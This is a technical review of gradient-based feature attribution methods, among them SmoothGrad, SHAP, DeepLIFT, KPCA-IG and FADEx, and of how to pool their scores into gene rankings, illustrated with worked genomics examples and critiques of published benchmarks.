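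In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed a photograph into a copy with imperceptible noise and tracked a trained image classifier's derivatives for one pixel. The classifier labeled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives changed substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

This variation may be a real property of the model. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical networks with smoothed versions of the ReLU. On all four image datasets, with ten random seeds each, smoother units produced less grainy gradients on average. Much of the apparent noise therefore seems to come from sharp changes in f, which the gradient correctly reflects.

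But a sharp change can be too small to matter. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂)

at the input (0, 0). The gradient is 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, so saliency ranks x₂ first. Yet no change in x₂, however large, can move the output by more than 0.01 from its value at this input.

### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred function

SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input n times and averages the gradients:

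SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

To see what this average estimates, replace f(x) with its own average over the noise,

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] = ∫ f(x + u) q(u) du,

where q is the Gaussian density. This is f after Gaussian blurring. The density q(u) does not depend on x, so differentiating both sides gives

∇f_σ(x) = ∫ ∇f(x + u) q(u) du = E[∇f(x + ε)].

The right-hand side is exactly what SmoothGrad approximates, so SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the blurred function. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves this result and also derives the equivalent form

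∇f_σ(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ².

This is the formula for the slopes of a least-squares linear fit. SmoothGrad with many samples thus gives the same answer as scattering points around x, recording the output at each one, and fitting a linear model to the results. The noise level sets how far the points spread.

In the example, blurring leaves the gradient for x₁ at 1 and multiplies the gradient for x₂ by exp(−(1000σ)²/2). With σ = 0.001, the gradient for x₂ is about 6.1 and x₂ ranks first, but with σ = 0.003 it falls to about 0.11 and x₁ ranks first.

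*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) shows that taking a gradient amplifies rapid ripples in f and adding noise suppresses them, so the combination passes a band of frequencies that depends on σ. For a ripple of fixed height, the formula above gives the largest smoothed gradient when the wavelength is 2πσ, or about six times the noise level. Changing σ therefore changes the scale of the ripples that SmoothGrad emphasizes.

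### Too little noise and too much

If the noise is much smaller than the ripples, SmoothGrad returns almost the same ranking as saliency. If it is too large, it flattens structure that matters. Suppose one gene switches the risk from 0 to 1 around a threshold, following a cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a patient at the threshold, the gradient is about 4. Smoothing with σ = 1 reduces it to 0.4, which ranks the gene below one with a steady slope of 0.5. The larger noise level is reasonable for studying broad changes in expression, but it hides how close this patient is to the threshold.

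Large noise also produces impossible inputs. Adding noise to a black pixel makes its brightness negative about half the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats such out-of-range samples as a separate source of noise and estimates its share in image saliency maps at up to 12.6%. In genotype data, noise turns counts of 0, 1 or 2 copies into fractions. In gene expression data, independent noise weakens the correlations between genes that normally rise and fall together.

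Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the input range gave the clearest images. For a standardized gene that ranges from about −3 to 3, 10% is 0.6. Across 2,000 genes, noise of that size moves a patient's expression profile by about 0.6 × √2000 ≈ 27 units, while a typical patient is about 45 units from the mean. The setting recommended for photographs could move expression profiles far from any real tumor. The variation between repeat measurements of the same sample is a more defensible starting point, since a ranking should not depend on differences that the laboratory cannot measure.

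Smilkov and colleagues also saw little visible improvement beyond 50 noisy copies, but a ranking may need more. In the ripple example with σ = 0.003, the gradient for x₂ has a standard deviation of about 7 across copies. Averaging 50 copies leaves a standard error of about 1, as large as the entire gradient for x₁. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies.

Some users average squared gradients instead. Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend this variant in their spectral analysis because positive and negative values cannot cancel. In this example, however, averaging the raw gradients removes the ripple because those values cancel, so squaring them preserves it. With σ = 0.003, the average squared gradient is about 50 for x₂ and 1 for x₁, so x₂ ranks first again.

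Even with enough samples, SmoothGrad is faithful to the blurred function f_σ and not necessarily to the original f. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) shows that, for a smooth function, SmoothGrad equals the ordinary gradient plus σ²/2 times the sum of the gradient's second derivatives, plus terms in higher powers of σ. In a ReLU network, those derivatives are zero inside each linear region, so the difference comes from noisy copies of the input that land in other regions. In their work with smoothed ReLUs, Mehrpanah and colleagues call the mismatch between the original and blurred functions an "explanation gap".

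Clearer attribution maps do not guarantee better feature rankings. In the 2026 comparison by Myana and colleagues, SmoothGrad did worse than Integrated Gradients on all three fidelity measures for all six ImageNet networks. But SmoothGrad averaged plain gradients in that comparison, so the result does not isolate the effect of the noise. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) found that smoothing improved the recovery of planted features in genotype data.

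Users can also smooth Integrated Gradients by averaging its attributions over noisy copies of each input. With 50 copies and 200 steps per copy, this takes 10,000 gradients per patient, or about 9.2 million for the largest survival group.

### SHAP, DeepLIFT and related methods

*SHAP* applies Shapley values to a model's predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define v(S) as the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the attribution of feature i is

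φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that excludes i. With 2,000 genes there are 2¹⁹⁹⁹ such sets, so users need approximations. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the distance from the mean.

*Expected gradients*, often called *Gradient SHAP* in software, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, give the formula

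EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ],

where each draw takes a random baseline x′ from the data and a random α between 0 and 1. The attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Since each draw needs one gradient, 200 draws cost about as much as 200 steps from a single baseline. Expected gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 tests with synthetic data, but mostly by small margins, such as 3.73 against 3.67. If the user supplies only one baseline, as Reynolds and Pan did, the formula reduces to Integrated Gradients with randomly placed steps.

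*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide each unit's relevance Rₖ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σₖ [aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ] Rₖ,

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k. If two inputs send 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer. A common variant adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that, in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, this variant gives the same result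 as multiplying the gradient by the input.

*DeepLIFT*, the method Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, compares every unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input. In the common "Rescale" version, it replaces the derivative of each nonlinear unit with the ratio

m = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input),

multiplies these ratios and the weights backward through the network, and finally multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In the earlier saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 2, and its output falls from 1 to 0, so m is 0.5. The attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as Integrated Gradients gives, but after one backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found the two methods usually close, except in networks that multiply units together, where DeepLIFT can violate completeness.

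*DeepSHAP* uses DeepLIFT to approximate SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee's original version uses the average input as its baseline. In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) show that this is incorrect for nonlinear models, and instead average DeepLIFT's attributions over many baselines. The attributions still depend on which baselines are chosen. When Chen et al. explained an older man's predicted mortality using the general population as baselines, age and gender were very important. With other older men as baselines, gender no longer mattered and physical activity became much more important.

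These methods differ in whether they multiply by the distance from a baseline:

| Method | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Saliency, SmoothGrad | None |
| Gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation | xᵢ, the distance from zero |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |
| Expected gradients, DeepSHAP with many baselines | xᵢ − x′ᵢ for each baseline, then averaged |
| SHAP | None in general, but xᵢ − E[xᵢ] for a linear model with independent features |

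Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with a model of total capital, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient ranks the second investment first because an extra dollar there earns more, so it is the better guide to where to put the next dollar. If someone invests $1,000 in the first and $10 in the second, multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives $1,050 and $100. These products rank the first investment higher and are the better guide to where the total came from.

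### From one score per sample to one ranking

Suppose Integrated Gradients returns these attributions for three genes in four patients:

| Gene | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | −4 | 3 | −3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Common pooling rules disagree about which gene is the most important:

| Pooling rule | A | B | C | Top gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
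| Absolute value of the mean | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | C |
| Mean absolute value | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | B |
| Median | 2 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Root mean square | 2 | 3.54 | 5 | C |
| Mean absolute value after normalizing each patient | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.24 | B |

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses the first two rules and says that the absolute value of the mean gives less weight to "uncertain" features, whose attributions have mixed signs. A feature with a constant effect can also have attributions with mixed signs. In a linear model with a mean baseline, the attribution of a gene is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), which is positive for patients above the mean and negative for those below. Averaged over all these patients, it is zero for every gene, whatever the weight. With a zero baseline, the average is wᵢE[xᵢ], which favors highly expressed genes. The signed mean is therefore a poor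 default for ranking genes.

The mean absolute value avoids this problem and is the usual choice for SHAP. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) points out that it omits the uncertainty of the score. Taking absolute values also prevents random errors from canceling. In the ripple example, SmoothGrad with 50 copies gives x₂ a score that varies around zero by about 1 from patient to patient. The mean absolute value for x₂ is about 0.8, close to the score of 1 for x₁, and adding more patients does not reduce it.

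Taking the median across patients misses genes that matter in only a minority of them, while the root mean square gives more weight to large individual scores. *CIMLA* (2023) uses the root mean square because, for a linear model with independent features of unit variance, it recovers the size of each weight, |wᵢ|.

If the model and baseline are equivalent on the raw and standardized scales, standardizing the inputs changes saliency rankings, which depend on each feature's units, but not Integrated Gradients attributions. In practice, training on raw inputs would probably produce a different model, because genes with large numerical values have more influence on training.

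Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling*, used standardized inputs and a more elaborate pooling rule. They divided each sample's absolute attributions by the length of its attribution vector, √(Σᵢ aᵢ²), averaged the results within each cancer type, and then averaged across types. The last step keeps common cancers from dominating. In their largest set of tumor types, the number of samples per type ranged from 36 to 1,095, so a plain average over all samples would have given the most common cancer about 30 times the weight of the rarest.

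Dividing by the length gives every patient similar influence. In the table, it moves gene C from second place to last, because patient 4's large attributions no longer count more than other patients'. This is useful if a few extreme predictions would otherwise determine the ranking. But it also magnifies the scores of patients whose attributions are all small, and those attributions may be mostly noise.

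Bontonou and colleagues pooled only correctly classified training samples. That suits a search for genes that support correct predictions, but it can hide features that mislead the model. A researcher looking for artifacts should therefore rank misclassified samples separately. A continuous output, such as a risk score, has no natural division into correct and incorrect predictions. Reynolds and Pan, who predicted height, averaged absolute attributions over all roughly 33,000 people in their test set.

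*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) notes that most global scores are sample averages, so they have sampling error. Gene C's mean absolute value of 2.5 has a standard error of 2.5 because it comes entirely from one patient. If such patients form a recognizable group, a single ranking may not be the best summary. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) instead groups samples with similar attributions and explains each group separately.

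### Why rare features get low pooled scores

Gene C would get this pattern of attributions if it were silent in three tumors and highly active in the fourth, with silence as the baseline. Any method that multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives a feature a score of zero when it equals its baseline, so most of the scores in a rare feature's average are zeros.

Genetic variants show how large the effect can be. Suppose a linear model predicts height from the number of copies of each variant, with zero copies as the baseline. One variant has a frequency of 0.5% and adds 1 unit of height per copy. Another has a frequency of 20% and adds only 0.1. Under random mating, people carry an average of 0.01 copies of the rare variant and 0.4 copies of the common one. The pooled scores are:

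| Pooled score | Rare variant | Common variant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gradient | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mean absolute Integrated Gradients | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| Root mean square of Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The mean absolute Integrated Gradients score is four times as high for the common variant as for the rare one, although the rare variant has ten times the effect per copy. The rare variant also explains about three times as much of the variation in predicted height, because explained variation depends on the square of the effect. Averaging only over carriers gives about 1 for the rare variant and 0.11 for the common one.

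Carriers' scores are less reliable when there are few carriers to learn from. Among 300,000 people, about 3,000 would carry the rare variant, but a study of 300 would have only about three. A high score in the smaller study could easily reflect something else those three people have in common.

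## Ranking features through kernel PCA and other nonlinear embeddings

Researchers often compute an embedding of their samples before training a predictor, or instead of training one. An embedding gives each patient two or three coordinates and places patients with similar expression profiles close together. If the coordinates are a differentiable function of gene expression, their derivatives can rank the genes, just as the derivatives of a risk score can. The resulting list looks much like one from a survival network, but it ranks genes by their influence on a patient's coordinates rather than on the patient's predicted outcome.

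### How kernel PCA places a sample

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight directions along which samples vary most. Kernel PCA finds curved ones by working with similarities between samples. A common measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−σ‖x − x′‖²),

which is 1 for identical samples and falls toward 0 as they move apart. With n samples, the method has four steps:

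1. Compute the similarity of every pair of samples. This gives the kernel matrix K, which has n rows and n columns however many genes there are.
2. Center the matrix. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole matrix.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the centered matrix with the largest eigenvalues. Eigenvector j contains one weight, aₛⱼ, for each sample s.
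4. Project. The coordinate of a sample x on component j is

zⱼ(x) = Σₛ aₛⱼ [k(x, x⁽ˢ⁾) − k̄ₛ],

where k̄ₛ is the average similarity of sample s to all the samples.

If two patients differ by 3 units in gene A and 1 unit in gene B, their squared distance is 10. With σ = 0.1, their similarity is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The centered kernel matrix has 0.32 on the diagonal and −0.32 elsewhere. Its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is (0.71, −0.71), which places the patients at 0.45 and −0.45.

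Two patients who differ by 1 unit in each of ten genes also have a squared distance of 10. These differences produce the same matrix and the same map, so the matrix alone doesn't show which genes separate the patients.

One could try to recover the genes by finding the expression profile that maps to a given point on a component, but this pre-image problem usually has no exact solution. The kernel corresponds to a dot product in a space with many more dimensions, where every real profile has length 1 because k(x, x) = 1. The midpoint between the two patients in that space has a squared length of (1 + 0.37)/2, or about 0.68, so no profile can map to it. Approximate solutions exist, but Briscik, Dillies and Déjean (2023), in *Improvement of variables interpretability in kernel PCA*, point out that they involve non-convex optimization and are typically unstable.

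### KPCA-IG: differentiating the kernel

Ranking the genes doesn't require a pre-image, because zⱼ(x) depends on the expression values and has a derivative with respect to each gene. Reverter, Vegas and Oller (2014), in *Kernel-PCA data integration with enhanced interpretability*, used these derivatives to draw arrows on a kernel PCA plot, showing which way each sample would move if one gene increased. The user had to choose which genes to draw. KPCA-IG (Briscik and colleagues, 2023) uses the lengths of the arrows to rank all the genes.

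The derivative of the Gaussian kernel with respect to gene i is

∂k(x, x⁽ˢ⁾)/∂xᵢ = −2σ (xᵢ − xᵢ⁽ˢ⁾) k(x, x⁽ˢ⁾).

The averages k̄ₛ do not depend on x, so they drop out, and the coordinate on component j changes at the rate

∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ = −2σ Σₛ aₛⱼ (xᵢ − xᵢ⁽ˢ⁾) k(x, x⁽ˢ⁾).

With q retained components, each gene has q such rates at each sample, and together they form its arrow. KPCA-IG takes the length of the arrow and averages it over the n samples:

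rᵢ = (1/n) Σₜ √( Σⱼ (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)² ), with the derivatives taken at sample t.

For the two patients above, the score is 0.156 for gene A and 0.052 for gene B. The scores have the same 3-to-1 ratio as the differences in expression, although the kernel matrix contains only the total distance. With a linear kernel, the arrows would be the same at every sample, and each gene's score would equal the size of its loadings in ordinary PCA, apart from the scaling of the components.

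Briscik, Heimida and Déjean write in *Variables Interpretability with Kernel PCA*, the manual for the method's R package, that the "IG" in KPCA-IG stands for Interpretable Gradient. The abbreviation is misleading because, unlike Integrated Gradients, KPCA-IG has no baseline or path, and its scores do not satisfy completeness. The method is closer to averaged saliency, but it differentiates map coordinates instead of a network's output. As with saliency, the scores depend on the units of each gene, and Briscik, Heimida and Déjean advise users to scale their data where relevant. The software can also pool the samples in other ways, including by median or trimmed mean.

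### What the benchmarks measured

Briscik and colleagues compared KPCA-IG with three other ways to select genes without using labels. The first, the Laplacian score, is a quick formula. The second, NDFS, is designed for clustering and needs the number of groups in advance. The third is based on kernel PCA, like KPCA-IG. It shuffles one gene's values among the samples, recomputes the kernel matrix and measures how much it has changed.

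The data came from 50 patients with 4,434 genes (Glioma), 174 with 9,182 (Carcinom) and 165 with 12,626 (GPL93, normal and cancerous prostate tissue). The samples fall into four, eleven and four known groups. For each method, Briscik and colleagues clustered the samples using only the top-ranked genes and compared the clusters with the known groups. Accuracy is the share of samples in the right group, and normalized mutual information runs from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. With 150 genes, the means over 20 clustering runs were:

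| Data | Measure | Laplacian score | NDFS | Kernel shuffling | KPCA-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | Accuracy | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Glioma | Mutual information | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Glioma | Seconds to rank | 0.4 | 84.6 | 620.9 | 2.9 |
| Carcinom | Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Carcinom | Mutual information | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Carcinom | Seconds to rank | 1.4 | 391.8 | 7,937.6 | 30.5 |
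| GPL93 | Accuracy | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GPL93 | Mutual information | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| GPL93 | Seconds to rank | 2.1 | 1,277.4 | 17,691.4 | 39.8 |

KPCA-IG's clearest advantage is speed. On the prostate data, it took 40 seconds, compared with nearly five hours for shuffling, and reached almost the same accuracy. Its clustering results are respectable but uneven. On Glioma, it had the lowest mutual information of the four methods with both 150 and 300 genes, but on GPL93 it had the highest with 300.

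These results are weak evidence about faithfulness to the embedding, because a perfectly faithful ranking will do badly on this test if the main directions of the map follow something other than the known groups. The benchmark also had no randomly chosen genes for comparison. Venet and colleagues found that random gene sets predicted breast cancer survival well, so it would be useful to know how well 150 random genes recover the groups.

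### The liver data and the literature search

Briscik and colleagues used random rankings in their largest example. It had 257 liver samples: 152 tumors, 91 of non-tumorous tissue from patients with liver cancer, and 14 from normal livers. Each sample had 54,613 probes, the spots on a microarray that measure gene activity. Ranking the probes by their effect on the first two components took about 11 minutes.

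The test rebuilt the map from the top-ranked probes and measured how cleanly the samples separated into two clusters. Across thousands of list lengths, the KPCA-IG lists consistently separated the samples better than random lists did. This is evidence that the ranking finds probes that carry the structure of the map, although random lists are a weak baseline. Briscik and colleagues also ranked the probes on 192 samples and found that the selected probes explained a similar share of the variance in the other 65. They repeated this for five random splits but did not report how closely the five lists agreed.

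The scores near the top are very close together. In thousandths, the first probe scores 0.428 and the 25th scores 0.410, with standard deviations of about 0.12. If those are standard deviations across the 257 samples, each mean has a standard error of roughly 0.008. Adjacent probes differ by less than 0.001 on average, so the order within the top 25 probably means very little.

Briscik and colleagues checked the list against published biological findings by searching the literature on the top 25 probes. The second probe measures the gene TTC36, which is less active in tumors on their map and which earlier work had described as a possible suppressor of liver cancer. CDK1 is more active in tumors, and several studies had linked high CDK1 levels to a poor prognosis. They found similar support for many of the others.

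This shows that the list is plausible and that KPCA-IG can pick out known cancer genes without labels. It doesn't show that KPCA-IG does so better than a simpler method, because nobody ran the same search on 25 genes from another ranking. The literature on cancer genes is enormous, and some of the matches are loose. The studies cited for PRC1, for example, concern cervical, kidney and adrenal tumors. At least six of the genes (CDK1, CCNB1, PRC1, ASPM, RACGAP1 and RRM2) have well-known roles in cell division or in making DNA for it. They may all reflect the same proliferation signal that Venet and colleagues found in their random gene sets.

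The top-ranked gene, ARPC5, did not differ visibly between tumor and non-tumor tissue, and neither did IPO11, C3orf38 or SCOC. Briscik and colleagues suggest that these genes explain other variation or interact with the genes that do differ, and they note that kernel PCA is not designed to separate groups. A gene can rank first because it varies with a patient's age or with the day a laboratory processed the samples, while a gene that predicts survival well can rank near the bottom if it has little effect on the retained components. The ranking does not use outcome data, so it can't identify biomarkers by itself.

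### Using the outcome to choose the directions

Supervised methods use the outcome to guide the reduction. *Gradient-based kernel dimension reduction for supervised learning* (Fukumizu and Leng, 2018) looks for a few linear combinations of the features that keep all the information the features contain about the outcome. Suppose the expected outcome is (x₁ + x₂)². Its derivative with respect to each feature is 2(x₁ + x₂), so the gradient is a multiple of (1, 1) for every patient. Estimating gradients for many patients therefore identifies x₁ + x₂ as the relevant combination.

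The method uses the same kernel derivatives as KPCA-IG. Let D be the matrix of derivatives ∂k(x, x⁽ˢ⁾)/∂xᵢ at a sample, with one row per sample s and one column per feature i. The squared arrow lengths in KPCA-IG are the diagonal entries of

Dᵀ A Aᵀ D,

where the columns of A are the retained eigenvectors. Fukumizu and Leng instead compute

M = Dᵀ (K + nεI)⁻¹ G (K + nεI)⁻¹ D,

where G contains the similarities between the samples' outcomes and ε is a small number that stabilizes the inverse. They average M over the samples and take its leading eigenvectors as the directions. The outcome enters only through G. A gene that moves patients around the map without changing their outcomes contributes little to M, however much it varies.

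Some older methods average the gradients themselves, so opposite gradients can cancel. M avoids this because it contains products of gradients.

On simulated data with ten features, two of which mattered, the method had mixed results against an older iterative one. With 100 samples, its mean error was 0.21 on one problem, compared with 0.09 for the older method, and 0.15 on another, compared with 0.18. On recordings of spoken letters, a variant reduced 617 features to 25 directions. A simple nearest-neighbor classifier using those directions had an error rate of 3.91%, close to the 3.27% of the best neural network listed for those data.

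Each direction the method outputs mixes all the features. A user who wants a feature ranking could sort the diagonal entries of the averaged M, but Fukumizu and Leng did not test this. Their basic method finds at most as many directions as there are classes, so it would find at most two if the classes were patients who lived and patients who died. The variant used on the spoken letters removes that limit. None of the tests used data resembling 2,000 genes measured in a few hundred patients, where gradients are much harder to estimate.

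*SVM-RFE* adds the outcome at a later stage. It trains a support vector machine, a type of kernel classifier, and draws its decision function as arrows on the kernel PCA map. It then measures the average angle between these arrows and each feature's arrows. This distinguishes genes that move samples toward a different prediction from genes that move them in other directions.

### Networks trained on components

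A network can also take the components as its inputs. Briscik, Tazza and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised multiple kernel learning approaches for multi-omics data integration*, built such a model, called Deep MKL, to combine gene expression with two other kinds of molecular data. Kernel PCA reduces each kind separately, and a network predicts the diagnosis from the components. To find biomarkers, they first used Integrated Gradients to rank the components, then applied KPCA-IG to the most important ones to rank the genes. (The two meanings of "IG" therefore occur in one pipeline.)

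They chose two steps because, in their view, the kernel transformation breaks the link between genes and components. But KPCA-IG itself supplies the missing link, the derivatives ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the network's output f for each gene directly:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂f/∂zⱼ)(∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ).

The two approaches can disagree. Suppose f = z₁ − z₂. Gene A raises both components at a rate of 1, and gene B raises only z₁, at a rate of 0.5. KPCA-IG gives A a score of √2 and B a score of 0.5. By the chain rule, A's effects cancel and its gradient is 0, while B's is 0.5. The two-step ranking therefore puts A first even though A has no effect on the prediction. It shows which genes move a sample along components that the network uses, but not whether the network relies on those genes.

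Integrated Gradients can run through the whole pipeline in the same way, starting from a baseline expression profile. The gene attributions then satisfy completeness, even though the path is curved in the space of components.

The chain rule is simpler still for ordinary PCA. The components are z = Wᵀ(x − μ), where μ is the mean profile and the columns of W are the retained directions, so the gradient with respect to the genes is W times the gradient with respect to the components. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) applies this rule to carry gradients through a PCA layer inside an image network.

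Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization*, warn that explanations carried back through PCA are only approximate, because PCA discards some variance and cannot be inverted. This applies to attributions computed for the components and then redistributed among the genes. The gradient is exact for the full pipeline from genes to prediction, since the chain rule needs the projection matrix W and not its inverse. The pipeline loses information earlier, when it drops components that the network might have used.

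When two standardized genes have a correlation of 0.9, their sum accounts for 95% of the variance and their difference for 5%, so a user might well keep only the sum. If the outcome depends on the difference, the network can't learn that relationship, and no attribution method will reveal what it missed. If the outcome equals x₁, the best linear prediction from the sum is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which gives both genes a gradient of 0.5 even though x₂ doesn't affect the outcome. These gradients are correct for the pipeline, but they are equal because of the PCA step.

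When 2,000 genes are reduced to 20 linear components, every patient's gradient lies in the same 20-dimensional space, so a gene with small loadings on all 20 components can never rank high. Components that explain little variance can still matter for prediction. In Deep MKL's model of Alzheimer's disease, the three most important components for gene expression were the first, the second and the 21st. The model kept 120 components, and keeping only 20 would have excluded the 21st.

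Nguyen and colleagues propose initializing the network's first layer with the PCA directions. The layer stays frozen while the rest of the network adapts, and then the whole network trains together. While the layer is frozen, the model is equivalent to one trained on the components and has equivalent gradients. Once the layer is trained too, it can recover information from the discarded directions, although everything must still pass through the same small number of units.

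### Maps without a formula: t-SNE and UMAP

Many published maps of gene expression are made with t-SNE or UMAP, which optimize the positions of the samples so that neighbors stay together. Standard t-SNE produces only these positions and no function for placing a new sample, so there is nothing to differentiate.

In July 2026, Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, proposed estimating the derivatives from neighboring samples. For a sample x at map position y, their method finds the nearest neighbors in the original data and looks up their map positions. It then fits a matrix J such that

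(neighbor's position − y) ≈ J (neighbor's features − x).

This matrix estimates the local Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each map coordinate with respect to each feature. FADEx fits it by least-squares regression, giving closer neighbors more weight and penalizing large entries. When there are more than 50 features, FADEx first applies PCA to the neighborhood, keeping 95% of the variance, and then uses the chain rule to convert the derivatives back to the original features.

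To get one score per feature, FADEx decomposes J into two perpendicular directions in feature space, v₁ and v₂, along which the map stretches by factors λ₁ ≥ λ₂. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = |v₁ᵢxᵢ| + (λ₂/λ₁)|v₂ᵢxᵢ|.

The factor xᵢ makes this score similar to gradient × input. Suppose increasing feature 1 by one unit moves a sample 2 units to the right on the map, and increasing feature 2 by one unit moves it 1 unit up. At x = (0.1, 2), the scores are 0.1 and 1, so feature 2 ranks first even though the map is twice as sensitive to feature 1. When gene expression values are standardized, a gene at its average level always scores zero. The columns of J, which FADEx also reports as arrows, show sensitivity better and can be compared directly with the arrows in KPCA-IG.

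Meneses and colleagues tested the Jacobian by fitting it to 70% of each sample's neighbors and using it to predict the direction in which the other 30% lie on the map. The predictions were good when the neighborhood was a suitable size, often around 10% of the dataset, and the t-SNE or UMAP settings favored smooth maps. On a strongly curved dataset, larger neighborhoods usually made the predictions worse.

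They also built a dataset with 12 features and three clusters, each defined by shifting four of the features. After UMAP mapped the samples, each cluster's four shifted features had the highest average scores in that cluster. In another test, they took images of handwritten digits, removed the 15 top-ranked pixels from the zeros and repeated the mapping. The cluster of zeros lost much of its separation from the other digits. Removing pixels chosen by ClusterShapley, a method that needs to know the clusters in advance, had a similar effect. In a follow-up test, removing random pixels had a smaller effect.

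The paper describes FADEx as nearly ten times faster than its competitors, but its speed advantage varies in the paper's own timings. On the spoken letters, FADEx took 0.41 seconds per sample, compared with 0.72 for the fastest alternative and 7.88 for ClusterShapley. On a small breast cancer dataset, it was as fast as a method designed for t-SNE.

None of the datasets had more than 784 features. In a dataset of 500 patients and 2,000 genes, a neighborhood of 10% would contain 50 patients, whose differences from x span at most 50 dimensions. The regression can't separate the effects of genes that vary together among those 50 patients, so it divides the importance among them. Meneses and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations become less reliable when the local PCA distorts the neighborhood.

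A map can depart from the labels a researcher cares about. In one FADEx example, t-SNE mapped 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs using features from an image network. Most of the photographs formed two large groups, but a few small clusters contained both species. FADEx traced these clusters to wire fences and grids, which filled much of each photograph in them.

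## How the kernel bandwidth changes the ranking and how to choose it

KPCA-IG requires the user to choose σ, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Briscik and colleagues used a different σ for each benchmark dataset and left the effect of the kernel on the ranking to future work. In an example with two genes, changing σ has a large enough effect to reverse their order, even though the same gene separates the groups whatever the value of σ.

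### What σ does to each score

In the derivatives behind the KPCA-IG scores, each sample s contributes its weight aₛⱼ times

−2σ (xᵢ − xᵢ⁽ˢ⁾) k(x, x⁽ˢ⁾).

This is a difference multiplied by a similarity. Very close samples contribute little because the difference is small, and very distant ones because the similarity is small. For two samples at distance d, the product is proportional to d · exp(−σd²), which peaks when d equals the bandwidth h = 1/√(2σ). The scores therefore mostly reflect differences between samples roughly h apart, much as the noise level in SmoothGrad determines the scale of the ripples it emphasizes.

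A large σ means a narrow bandwidth here, but many papers write the kernel as exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where a large σ means a wide one. Copying a value of σ from one paper into software that uses the other convention can therefore produce a wide kernel when the user wanted a narrow one, or the reverse.

When the bandwidth is very wide, every similarity is close to 1, and the derivative becomes

−2σ Σₛ aₛⱼ (xᵢ − xᵢ⁽ˢ⁾) = 2σ Σₛ aₛⱼ xᵢ⁽ˢ⁾.

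The xᵢ term drops out because centering makes the weights sum to zero. The remaining term is the same for every patient and is proportional to the gene's loading on an ordinary principal component times the square root of that component's eigenvalue. KPCA-IG then ranks the genes as ordinary PCA would. If the genes are standardized, this ranking sorts them by how much of their variance the retained components explain.

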